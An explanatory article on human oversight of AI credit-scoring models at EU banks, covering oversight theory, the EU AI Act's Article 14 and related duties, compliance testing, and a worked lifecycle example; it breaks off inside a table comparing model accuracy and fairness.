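# Human oversight and intervention in high-risk AI systems at banks, from design to retirement

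## What human oversight of a bank's AI system means

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) in banking is the set of arrangements that let named people understand an AI system, monitor it, and correct or stop it. Banks use AI to estimate whether borrowers will repay, screen payments for fraud and money laundering, trade, and answer customers. Lawmakers and bank supervisors treat oversight as a safeguard where a faulty output could lead a bank to wrongly refuse a loan or block a payment, although researchers disagree about how well it works. Oversight starts with the decision to use a model, before anyone has trained it, and lasts until the bank has switched the system off and dealt with the decisions it left behind.

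In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a woman applies online for a €10,000 loan. The bank's model compares her income, debts and payment history with those of past borrowers and produces a score that represents her estimated chance of repaying. The bank automatically approves applications that score 620 or more, automatically declines those below 560, and refers the rest to a credit officer. She scores 548 and is refused within a minute. But the credit register that supplies the bank's data still lists a car loan she paid off in the spring. Without that entry, she would have scored 600, and an officer would have read her file.

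Nobody at the bank saw the application before the refusal went out, so nobody could have caught the stale entry in time. Other people could make a difference earlier or later. Developers could have tested how far the register lags behind events. The committee that set the lower cut-off could have required an officer to check refusals that fall just below it. Months afterwards, a monitoring team might notice that refusals had risen among people who had recently repaid a loan, but only if someone had counted them. Only an employee with authority to reopen the case can still help the woman with this application, by correcting the record and running the score again if she complains.

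Wrong refusals are also hard to see. A bank's accounts show the loss when a borrower defaults, but if the bank turns away someone who would have repaid, it never gets the repayment history that would show the score was wrong.

Refusing a good borrower is not always a malfunction. Suppose the bank earns €600 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses €5,400 on one that defaults. If p is the probability of default, lending breaks even when 600 × (1 − p) = 5,400 × p, which gives p = 10%. If the bank declines everyone above 10%, then among applicants just over the cut-off it will refuse roughly nine who would have repaid for every one who would have defaulted. These refusals result from the cut-off, a business decision that only the people who set it can change. The woman, by contrast, was refused because of false information in the data, which better data would fix.

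### Oversight and the power to intervene

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically someone with the authority to influence its operation or effects. That person may step in while the system runs, reverse a faulty decision, or adjust parameters to improve later results. Such acts are interventions because they change what happens. A credit officer who overrides the model's output and a manager who suspends the model are both intervening. Someone who only reads and files a monitoring report is overseeing the system without intervening.

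The same paper sets out four conditions a person must meet for oversight to reduce risk, and each has a counterpart in a bank.

The person overseeing the system needs causal power, meaning the ability to change the system or its effects. Someone who can only observe lacks this power, as does someone with "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or interventions that the workplace ignores by default. How much power is enough depends on the setting. Sterz and colleagues suggest that a factory robot may need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants it may be enough that someone can disregard the output and report problems to the supplier. The same powers may be enough in credit scoring when the error affects a single file. If the model scores thousands of files wrongly, someone also needs to be able to stop it.

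Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. It does not require perfect knowledge, but an officer who sees only "548, decline" cannot tell that an old car loan produced the number, and has nothing to investigate. Self-control includes the ability to stay attentive. The paper's example is a person who watches a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that the mind wanders. Long queues of near-identical files can have the same effect. The last condition is fitting intentions, which means that the person must want to reduce the risk. Pay that depends on the number of files closed gives them an incentive to work quickly instead.

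The paper's definition is too narrow for a bank in one respect. Sterz and colleagues hold that monitoring a system's performance and making engineering decisions are not part of oversight, even if the person who oversees the system also does them. But in the case of the declined loan, the choice of cut-offs determined whether any human would see the file. If oversight excludes that choice, a bank could claim to oversee its referred applications carefully while nobody was responsible for how few it referred.

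### In the loop, on the loop, and deciding whether to have a loop

With a human in the loop, a person must act before an output takes effect, as when a credit officer approves or declines a referred application. The officer is a reviewer, someone who examines individual outputs, and a decision that differs from the system's output is an override. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person monitors it and can step in. For example, a bank may let software block suspicious card payments at night while an analyst on duty can release them or switch off a faulty rule.

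Other people decide whether the bank should use a system at all, for which customers, and within what limits. They may never see an individual output, but their decisions determine how much the reviewer and the analyst can do.

The labels describe a person's role in relation to a particular output, so a single model can fall under more than one of them. In the example, applications between 560 and 620 have a human in the loop. Those outside the band have at most a human on the loop, who monitors aggregate approval rates and defaults. A bank that says its credit model "has a human in the loop" may therefore be describing a small share of its decisions, so it is useful to ask how large that share is and which applicants fall into it.

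Some designs send a decision to a person when the system is uncertain. In conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues describe, the model returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The decision goes through automatically if the set holds a single answer, and otherwise a person picks from the several answers in it. For certain tasks, this makes the joint decisions more accurate. In lending, an application would go to an officer if the set included both "will repay" and "will default". The method might not have helped the woman with the old car loan, because its guarantee holds only on average across similar cases, and a model can assign high confidence to a prediction based on wrong data.

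Putting a person in the loop also creates a risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Experiments on how well reviewers resist it have had mixed results. Reviewers also override accurate outputs, so the override rate is a poor measure on its own. If officers depart from the model in one case out of 200, the model may be very good, or the officers may have stopped checking its outputs. To find out which, the bank has to examine a sample of cases where the officers agreed with the model.

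### The human decision at each stage

People make a different decision at each stage in the lifecycle of a bank's AI system. *Approaching Emergent Risks* (McGee, 2024), a study based on interviews with nine practitioners in the UK financial sector, found that the importance of managing risk at every stage is a common theme in the research literature. Job titles and committees vary from bank to bank, but the division of labour below is typical.

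| Stage | Decision | Who takes it | What they can still change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and design | Should a model score these applicants, and which outcomes may be automatic? | Head of the lending business, with risk and legal staff | Everything, including whether to go ahead |
| Data and training | Which past loans and which facts about applicants should the model learn from? | Developers and the owners of the data | Inputs, the definition of default, the type of model |
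| Validation | Does the model work as its developers say, and for whom does it work badly? | Specialists who did not build it | They can demand repairs or advise against use |
| Approval | May it go live, with which cut-offs and limits? | A credit or model risk committee | Cut-offs, the width of the referral band, conditions of use |
| Operation | Should this output stand? Should the system keep running? | Reviewers for single cases, the manager responsible for the model for the whole | Single decisions, suspension, past decisions that the bank reopens |
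| Change | Does an altered model need fresh validation? | The responsible manager and the validators | The new version, or a return to the old one |
| Retirement | When does the model stop, and what replaces it? | The responsible manager and the committee | The replacement, and the handling of open complaints |

Across the stages in this table, the bank learns more about the system but finds it harder to change. The people who decide its purpose can change anything, but they have no results to guide them. After the model has run for two years, the bank knows far more about its faults, but correcting them means interrupting a working business and perhaps reopening thousands of decisions. Later oversight also depends on early decisions about records. A complaint handler can reconstruct a refusal only if someone at the design stage decided that the system would store the inputs behind each score.

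Oversight must continue after approval mainly because of drift, a change over time in the incoming data, or in how they relate to outcomes, that can make a model less accurate. For example, a lender that launches a mobile app may suddenly attract younger applicants than those in its model's training data. Or the applicants may stay the same while rents rise, so that an income that once comfortably supported a loan no longer does. Staff can detect the change in applicants' ages within weeks by comparing new applications with the training data. The full effect of higher rents appears only when borrowers miss payments, which may take a year or more, and the model's scores look normal until then.

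Much of this routine predates AI. Model risk management is banks' established practice of listing, testing, approving and monitoring the models they rely on. In the literature McGee surveys, scholars disagree about whether it is adequate for AI. Some regard it as a sound foundation that needs better testing and data management, while others find it too detached from the rest of a firm's risk management. The second criticism bears directly on oversight, because a model can pass every statistical test in validation and still go to a lending department with too few officers to read the files the model refers to them.

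### Three aims that come apart

People who call for human oversight of a credit model may want it to catch errors, so that fewer decisions are wrong overall. They may want it to protect each applicant's right to learn the reasons for a decision, contest them and get a proper hearing. Or they may want an identifiable person or body to be accountable for what the system does. Sterz and colleagues base their account on reducing risk and see no inherent conflict between that and accountability. They are probably right in principle, but individual measures often serve one aim and miss another.

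A bank can catch errors efficiently by checking 500 randomly chosen refusals each quarter. If 2% of all refusals rest on an outdated register entry, the sample will contain about ten such cases, enough for an alert team to spot the pattern and repair the data feed. But the bank must also reopen earlier refusals to help an applicant who was turned down because of such an entry in the first week of the quarter.

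A right to ask for human review could get a rejected applicant her loan, but it is a weak tool for finding faults across the whole portfolio. Only applicants who suspect a mistake and have the time to pursue it will ask, and she has little reason to suspect one unless the bank tells her which debts it counted. The reviewer may also base the decision on information the model did not use, such as a signed contract for a better job. That may be fairer to her, but it may or may not make the bank's lending more accurate.

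The bank could instead require an officer to sign every refusal, so that the record always names someone responsible. If the officer has forty seconds and sees only the score, they will catch almost no mistakes. Critics of oversight fear that it will be used in this way to legitimise imperfect systems. Such a signature probably doesn't even achieve accountability. According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who has causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome. An officer without the time or information to judge does not meet these conditions, even if the record names them, and responsibility moves back towards the managers who designed the job.

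### How widely EU banks use AI

Almost every bank in the EU now faces these questions in some form. The European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that develops common rules for banks, reports in *Nearly all EU banks use AI, tokenisation is gaining momentum* (2026) that 99% of banks in the EU and the wider European Economic Area use AI, up 26 percentage points from 2023. The figure doesn't show how much banks rely on AI, since a bank that only uses it to summarise documents counts the same as one that uses it to score every borrower.

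The EBA's *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) lists a wide range of uses: assessing creditworthiness, detecting fraud and money laundering, grouping customers by behaviour, modelling risk, supporting customers, and internal work such as writing code and taking minutes. In the same publication, 55% of surveyed banks reported using general-purpose or agentic AI in consumer-facing processes, for instance to flag suspicious activity or assist call-centre staff. Agentic AI consists of AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, using other software as they go. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, said in a speech covered in The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) that most current uses still involve limited autonomy, but that agents are beginning to take on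 more discretion in areas such as trading strategies.

Who can correct a system depends partly on who made it. Under the EU AI Act, the provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system under its own authority. A bank that builds and uses its own credit model is both. A bank that buys a finished model is normally only the deployer. It can change the cut-offs, train its officers and stop using the model, but it must ask the supplier to change the training data. Many arrangements fall between these two. The EBA's *Risk Assessment Questionnaire* (2026), a survey of 85 banks, lists seven possible origins for each group of AI uses, from off-the-shelf products of large technology companies, through outside models that the bank customises, to in-house development. The EBA also warns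 of new risks from dependence on a few technology providers. If several banks buy the same scoring model and it has a fault, each can suspend its own use, but all must wait for the supplier to repair it.

Of these uses, scoring consumers' creditworthiness carries the heaviest legal duties because the AI Act lists it as high-risk, as the European Parliament noted in a resolution on the financial sector. Those duties apply from 2 December 2027.

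## The EU AI Act's oversight duty for credit scoring

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, classifies AI systems mainly by the purpose their makers intend. Its Annex III lists eight areas, including employment, policing and access to essential services, and names the high-risk uses within each. Point 5(b) covers systems intended "to evaluate the creditworthiness of natural persons or establish their credit score", except those that detect financial fraud. A credit score often determines whether someone can borrow, rent a home or get a telephone contract, and lawmakers were especially worried about discrimination.

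The most detailed official reading of point 5(b) is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026* (2026), a guide by the compliance vendor Secure Privacy. No final version had appeared by early December. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national authorities will probably still use them as their starting point.

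In the draft, creditworthiness means a person's ability and willingness to pay, and a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label. The draft covers loans, mortgages, overdrafts and higher card limits. It excludes lending to companies, even when the owner backs the loan personally. It also excludes premium credit cards and loans for leisure or travel, which the Commission does not regard as essential. On that reading, the Act could cover a €10,000 loan for a new boiler but not one for a holiday. Few lenders could exploit this exclusion, because the provider must show that its system is intended solely for non-essential services, and a model that scores every kind of personal loan would not qualify.

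The draft also excludes systems that handle complaints about credit decisions, as long as they do not reassess the borrower. The Act's oversight duty would therefore not apply to software that sorts complaints by urgency, even though such software helps determine which wrongly refused applicants reach a person who can reopen their case.

### Why adding a reviewer does not change the classification

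Article 6(3), which the Commission calls a filter, can exempt a system with an Annex III purpose from the high-risk category. The provider must show that the system does one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of completed human work, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for a later assessment. Software that files payslips and bank statements into folders could qualify. The Commission would not accept the exemption if the software also marked some documents as more useful than others or recommended a decision. A provider that relies on the filter must document its reasons and register the system.

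Systems that profile people, including credit scoring systems, cannot use the filter. The Act takes its definition of profiling from the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law. Under that definition, profiling is the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their economic situation or reliability. The model in the loan example fits this definition, and it is hard to imagine a personal credit score that would not.

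According to the Commission, a credit-scoring system remains high-risk even if an officer confirms every score, because classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which is the same with or without a person in the loop. Data Protection Report (2026), a law-firm blog, concludes that there is no "human-in-the-loop exemption". Human involvement can serve as evidence that a system's task is procedural or preparatory, but that evidence does not change the classification of a system that profiles people.

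Splitting the model into parts does not exempt a bank from the duty either. Suppose one module reads income from payslips, a second estimates monthly spending and a third combines the two into a recommendation. The Commission would treat all three as a single system if their joint output materially influences the decision. It applies the same principle to AI agents that work through linked actions.

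### The dispute over simple scorecards

Annex III applies only to AI systems, so a lender with a simple enough model might fall outside the Act. Many lenders use scorecards, tables of points in which five years with the same employer might add 40 points and a missed payment in the past year might subtract 60. Developers often derive the points by logistic regression, an old statistical method for finding the weights that best separate past borrowers who repaid from those who defaulted.

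Under Article 3(1), an AI system operates with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions. Scorecards arguably fall outside this definition because a finished scorecard infers nothing, and the computer only adds up fixed points. The case for including them is that the points came from data, and that the definition sets no minimum level of complexity and does not require a system to adapt after deployment. The Commission's separate 2025 guidelines on the definition exclude some uses of linear and logistic regression that approximate established optimisation methods, which lenders could cite to argue that their scorecards are not AI systems.

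The European Commission's draft of May 2026 does not settle which automated decision systems are AI systems. It repeats that not all of them are and refers readers to the earlier guidelines. DLA Piper's *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), a law firm's commentary, describes deciding what counts as an AI system as the real difficulty for financial firms. They must work out which of their existing models are AI systems, where one system ends and the next begins, and whether a later modification could bring an old model into scope.

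The case for including points tables looks stronger on the Act's wording, at least where software derived the points from past loans. Applicants also have reason to favor inclusion, because an outdated car loan hurts them as much in a points table as in a neural network. Excluding the tables would have the advantage of encouraging lenders to keep models that an officer can read line by line, but applicants scored by those models would have no claim to the staffing, monitoring and explanations that the Act requires.

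### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Article 14 contains the oversight requirement. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, did not change the article's wording, as the European Commission's online edition of *Article 14* shows.

Paragraph 1 requires developers to design a high-risk system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. If an officer's screen shows only "548, decline", the developer has probably failed this requirement, and training the officer will not make up for it.

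Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The paragraph does not mention the bank's own losses. Tracking defaults is useful for the bank, but a monitoring team also has to examine refusals, for instance to see whether the model turns down women more often than men with similar finances. The duty also covers misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee, such as a bank applying a model built for small consumer loans to mortgages.

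Paragraph 3 requires oversight to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. It also requires the provider to identify two kinds of measures before the system goes into use. The provider builds the first kind into the system where technically feasible, such as a display of the facts that lowered a score, or a switch that sends all applications to officers. The deployer carries out the second kind, such as a limit on the number of files per officer or a second reading of refusals just below the cut-off. A supplier that sells one model to thirty banks will know little about how each staffs its credit department, so its advice on the second kind may be general.

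Paragraph 4 lists five things that the people who oversee the system must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

Point (a) covers understanding what the system can and cannot do, and monitoring it for anomalies. A credit officer should know, for example, if the register used for the score is several weeks out of date, or if the model was trained mostly on data from salaried employees and is less reliable for freelancers. An officer who knows about the register's delay has a reason to check whether an old car loan is still open.

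Point (b) is to remain aware of automation bias. This requirement is modest, since an officer can know about the bias and still give in to it. A bank could do more than warn officers, for example by having them record their own view of a file before they see the score.

The third ability, in point (c), is to interpret the output correctly. A score of 548 might stand for an estimated 13% chance of default, and an officer who does not know the scale cannot tell whether the gap between 548 and 560 is large or trivial. A list of reasons helps more, because an officer who read "Open car loan: minus 52 points" would have known exactly what to verify in the woman's application.

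Point (d) covers the power to decide not to use the system in a particular situation, and to disregard, override or reverse its output. Staff override an output before the decision takes effect and reverse it afterwards, so the bank needs procedures for both. The woman was refused within a minute, so staff only had time to reverse the decision. They cannot do that if the bank's software doesn't let them reopen a closed application.

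Point (e) is to intervene in the system's operation or stop it so that it halts in a safe state. A machine tool may only need to stand still, but a lender has to decide what a safe state is. Approving everyone is unsafe and refusing everyone harms applicants, so the sensible choice is probably to hold applications for officers or return to an older model. The bank also needs the capacity to do this, because if 2,000 applications arrive each day and the officers can read only 80, managers will hesitate to stop the model even when they should.

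The points in Article 14(4) correspond to three of the four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out. Points (d) and (e) correspond to causal power, points (a) and (c) to epistemic access, and point (b) to self-control. No point corresponds to the fourth condition, fitting intentions.

Only paragraph 5 of Article 14 requires people to confirm an output before anyone acts on it. At least two competent people must separately verify a match from a remote biometric identification system, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Paragraph 5 does not cover credit scoring, so Article 14 does not seem to require a human in the loop for each loan. A bank could comply with people on the loop, provided they have the five abilities. Data protection law is stricter about fully automated refusals.

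### Duties before and after the period of use

Article 14 concerns the period in which a system is in use. Other articles extend oversight in both directions.

| Article | Who acts | Duty | What it means for a credit model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Provider | Manage risks throughout the system's life | Look for groups the model scores badly, and look again once real applications arrive |
| 11 | Provider | Keep technical documentation, including an assessment of the oversight measures needed | Record why officers see some applications and not others |
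| 12 | Provider | Build in automatic logging of events | Make it possible to trace a refusal |
| 13 | Provider | Supply instructions for use | Tell the bank about accuracy, weaknesses and oversight measures |
| 20 | Provider | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that breaches the Act | Repair the model and warn every bank that uses it |
| 26 | Deployer | Staff, monitor and, if necessary, suspend the system | Give officers time, training and authority |
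| 27 | Deployer | Assess the effect on fundamental rights before first use | Name the applicants at risk and plan for complaints |
| 72 | Provider | Collect and analyse data on performance after launch | Ask banks about overrides, complaints and defaults |
| 73 | Provider | Report serious incidents to the authorities | Report a model that discriminates unlawfully |
| 86 | Deployer | Explain a decision to the person affected | Tell a refused applicant what counted against her |

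Several of these duties are weaker for credit than they appear in the table. Article 12 requires logs that help people identify risks and monitor the system, but it specifies minimum contents only for remote biometric identification. A credit model's log could record the time and the score but omit the register entry behind the score, which would make it of little use to the woman with the old car loan.

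The Act sets a high threshold for incident reporting. A serious incident means death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Only the last is likely in lending. A model that systematically disadvantages an ethnic group could qualify, and the provider would normally have at most 15 days after learning of the incident to report it. A single refusal based on an outdated entry would rarely qualify, so the authorities will learn of such errors only if someone notices a pattern.

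Whether oversight works from day to day depends more on the deployer's duties than on the provider's. According to the European Commission's online edition of *Article 26*, the people who oversee a system must have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it uses such a system, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months, which is short compared with a five-year loan. If the deployer has reason to think that the system may endanger people's rights even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use.

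A bank that complies with the governance rules in financial services law is deemed to meet the monitoring duty in Article 26, and it keeps its logs with the records it already holds under that law. The Act has no equivalent provision for staffing.

Credit scoring faces stricter rules on fundamental rights assessments than most private uses of AI. Article 27 mainly binds public bodies and companies that provide public services, but it also covers deployers of systems under point 5(b), so an ordinary commercial bank must carry out the assessment. The bank must describe how and how often it will use the system, which groups the system could harm, how people will oversee it, and what the bank will do if the harm occurs, including how it will handle complaints. It then sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. The assessment helps oversight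 because the bank must commit to a plan before it has invested in running the system.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies after a decision. A person significantly affected by the decision can ask the deployer to explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. A letter stating that the score was too low would hardly be enough. If the bank told the woman that an open car loan had counted heavily against her, she could send proof that she had repaid it. Article 86 might help her more than all the monitoring duties.

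### When a bank builds a model, buys one, or buys only the score

Every row of the table applies to a bank that develops its own credit model. Before the model goes live, the bank must also check that it conforms to the Act, sign a declaration, affix the CE mark that shows conformity and register the system. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* reproduces these steps from the Act. For credit scoring, the bank carries out the conformity check itself, without an outside inspector. Developing the model in-house has practical advantages, because the people who design the officer's screen can watch officers use it. But the bank also writes instructions to itself and then judges whether it has followed them, which is a good reason to give the conformity check to staff who did not build the model.

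A bank that buys a finished model has fewer duties but depends on what the supplier discloses. Before signing, it should find out for which applicants the model is less accurate, what the logs contain, who can stop the model and how quickly the supplier will respond to a fault. Then it has to staff the reviews, complete the Article 27 assessment and monitor results among its own customers. Article 26 also requires the bank to ensure that input data are relevant and representative, to the extent that it controls them. The bank can decide how recent credit register data must be before it relies on them, though it cannot correct the register itself.

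*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, a practitioner's article for the IAPP (an association of privacy professionals), predicts that firms will have to show evidence of how they use, monitor and log each system, and of how they escalate problems. It lists "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception, which some banks share.

A bank that buys a system can also become its provider without meaning to. The European Commission explains that this happens under Article 25 if the bank puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies it substantially, or uses a system that was not high-risk for a high-risk purpose. Moving the cut-off within the range in the supplier's instructions should not make the bank a provider, but retraining the model on its own customers' data may well do so. A bank that asks a general-purpose chatbot to assess loan applicants is likely to take on all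 of a provider's duties.

A third arrangement, in which the lender buys only a score that a credit agency calculates on its own system, is common but harder to classify. The Commission confirms in its draft that the agency's system is high-risk even though someone else uses the result, and it describes the agency as the deployer. If the bank feeds the score into its own AI model, it is the deployer of that second system and has its own duties. But if the bank only compares the score with a cut-off, it may not be deploying an AI system at all. The oversight duties would then fall on the agency, which does not see the loan decision and cannot reverse it. The bank can reverse the decision but might have no oversight duties under Article 26. Article 86 has the same weakness, because it gives the applicant a right against a deployer that takes the decision. The Commission could still close this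 gap in its planned guidelines on responsibilities between suppliers and users. The Court of Justice has already faced a very similar problem in data protection law.

### Dates, existing systems and penalties

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. In the recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lawmakers cite late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as reasons for the delay. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the extra time.

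The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 6 to 27, according to the amended text reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. The rules on post-market monitoring, incident reports and explanations are in Chapter IX, which still applies from the general date of 2 August 2026. This earlier date probably has little practical effect, because all three sets of rules apply only to high-risk systems, and the provision that makes credit scoring high-risk does not apply until December 2027.

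Two other changes in the Omnibus affect oversight. Firms no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI sufficiently, only take measures to support that understanding. Deployers of high-risk systems may now process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, a permission the Act previously gave only to providers. A bank that bought its model can therefore test for discrimination among its own applicants without waiting for the supplier.

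Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to a high-risk system that was in service before the start date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A credit model launched in November 2027 could therefore run for years without being subject to any of the duties in the table. The European Commission points to the definition of a material change in the banking rules on internal rating models for judging whether a change is significant.

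This exemption gives banks an awkward incentive to keep using a model that has drifted, because rebuilding it would trigger the AI Act's full set of duties, none of which apply if the model is left alone. Supervisors can still object under banking law, and applicants keep their data protection rights.

Authorities can fine a provider or deployer that breaches its main duties up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is higher for banks with a turnover above €500 million, so a bank with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Authorities cannot impose these fines for breaches of the credit-scoring duties until those duties apply.

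### Testing whether oversight is effective

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a system, but the Act does not define the word. European standards are supposed to supply the detail. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the law once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023, and they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). The standard meant to cover human oversight was still in development.

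Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, doubt that any standard will make compliance easy to test. The simplest test is a checklist, which an auditor uses to confirm that officers have been trained and told about automation bias, and that there is a stop button. A checklist is cheap and manageable for a small lender, but a lender could pass every item while its officers still approve whatever the model recommends. Langer and colleagues warn that until there are concrete standards, almost any arrangement could count as compliant, because a firm can always justify its choices after the fact.

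Alternatively, a bank could test its officers at work by inserting 50 files with deliberate errors, such as a repaid loan that still appears as open, into their normal queue. If they catch 30, the measured detection rate is 60%, but with so few files the true rate could plausibly be between about 46% and 74%. To tell reliably whether a new screen raises detection from 60% to 70%, the bank would need roughly 350 such files for each version of the screen. It would also have to count how often officers override correct scores, because an officer who overrides every score would catch every error. Langer and colleagues point out that such studies take expertise and money, that results from one setting may not apply in another, and that nobody knows how often to repeat the studies after the model or the staff change.

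They suggest combining the two methods, using practical tests where a checklist leaves doubt. This seems right for lending, since banks process enough applications to hide test files among them and could reserve larger trials for a new model or a redesigned screen. A lender with three credit officers will struggle to do even that, and shared studies across many lenders might serve it better.

*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) proposes a remedy based on contracts. Bauer, who runs a compliance consultancy, argues that a system's output doesn't show whether a person could step in, and that this ability fades precisely when the system works well. Assigning and training someone is visible but a poor sign of that ability. The provider should therefore promise to pay the client if its system fails. If a failure costs the client v and the client can prove it with probability θ, the payment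 L covers the loss on average only when L ≥ v/θ. For a loss of €10,000 and an even chance of proof, L must be at least €20,000. The promise is worth something only if the provider has the money and the courts will enforce a sum above the actual loss. Bauer knows of no court that has yet accepted the upkeep of human skill as a reason to enforce such a sum.

The proposal fits only a bank that buys its model from a supplier, and the refused applicant is not a party to the contract. Bauer also goes too far in claiming that a regulator can verify the ability no better than a client can, because a regulator could require a test with planted errors, which would reveal it.

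Such a test works only for errors that someone can define in advance. An entry for a repaid loan is plainly wrong. It is much harder to say whether a refusal is unfair, because fairness has several definitions and, as Langer and colleagues note, no system can satisfy all of them at once. A model might refuse equal shares of creditworthy men and women and still overestimate the risk for one group at the same score. Someone has to decide which of these results counts as unfair before a bank can test whether its officers notice unfair outputs, and Article 14 leaves that decision open.

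## A consumer credit model followed from design to retirement

A bank has to decide what counts as a wrong or unfair result before it builds a credit model, because every later check depends on that decision. Suppose the lender that refused the woman with the old car loan has built its own model and receives 100,000 loan applications in the first year. As before, it approves applicants who score 620 or more, declines those who score below 560 and refers the rest to credit officers. All figures about this bank are invented, but those from named studies are real.

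### Purpose and excluded uses

The head of consumer lending first reviews a short proposal for a model that uses past loans to estimate the chance that a private applicant for a loan of up to €20,000 will fall three months behind on payments within a year. She can reject the proposal but is more likely to narrow it. She excludes mortgages because the training data contain only small loans. She also forbids using the score in debt collection because it describes people as they were when they applied.

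She then defines an error as an outcome that differs from what the lending policy would have produced with correct facts. The woman's refusal was an error because an officer would have read her file if the register had been up to date. It is not an error to refuse someone whose estimated risk is just above the 10% limit, even if that person would have repaid, or to lend to someone who later falls ill and defaults. A broader definition would cover more of the harm to applicants, but staff could rarely tell from a file whether an outcome met it.

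The signed statement of purpose becomes useful when the marketing department asks to use the scores to decide whom to offer a credit card. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which US regulators issued in April 2026, recommends further analysis before a bank extends a model to a new use. Without a written purpose, staff may not notice that they are extending it. Canada's financial supervisor, OSFI, asks for more at this stage. Under its *Guideline E-23* (2025), which takes effect in May 2027, whoever proposes an AI model should consider whether it could produce biased outcomes and whether it needs alternative controls.

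The purpose also determines whether the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, and some banks seem not to have worked out whether they do. Deloitte's *Scaling model risk management to facilitate responsible growth leveraging advanced technology* (2025) reports a survey of 87 banks in Europe, the Middle East and South Africa. Of those that used AI, 36% applied it to credit decisions, but only around 10% reported any high-risk use. Lending to companies, which the Act does not count as high-risk, may explain part of the gap.

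If the head of lending cannot find officers to read the referred files, she should stop the project now, while stopping costs almost nothing.

### Data and proxies for protected traits

Developers next choose the inputs. With the applicant's permission, they can use a year of bank-account records to calculate average income, how much it varies and the number of overdrafts. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes how such inputs can help people who pay their rent on time but have never had a loan or a credit card.

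Lenders commonly rank possible inputs by information value. Developers divide an input into bands and compare the share of all defaulters in each band with the share of all repayers. If 30% of defaulters but only 10% of repayers had three or more overdrafts, the band's weight of evidence is ln(0.30/0.10), or about 1.1. Multiplying this by the difference between the two shares, 0.20, gives 0.22. The information value is the sum of these products over all bands. Real World Data Science's *The Hidden Statistics Behind Credit Risk* (2026) gives the conventional cut-offs as 0.02 for a weak predictor, 0.10 for a medium one and 0.30 for a strong one.

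An input can have a high information value partly because it is a proxy for a protected trait. A postcode, for example, may reveal a good deal about ethnic origin. Developers can search for proxies by running the same calculation with women and men in place of defaulters and repayers. But this tests only one input at a time, and a model with hundreds of inputs can reconstruct a trait from many weak clues. For this reason, *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026), a discussion paper from the French supervisor ACPR, describes the old practice of leaving out sensitive variables as largely obsolete.

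A test on real applications supports them. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, with sensitive attributes left out. It measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer, so guessing scores 0.5. It measured fairness by dividing the approval rate of a marginalised ethnic and socioeconomic group by that of other applicants.

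| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

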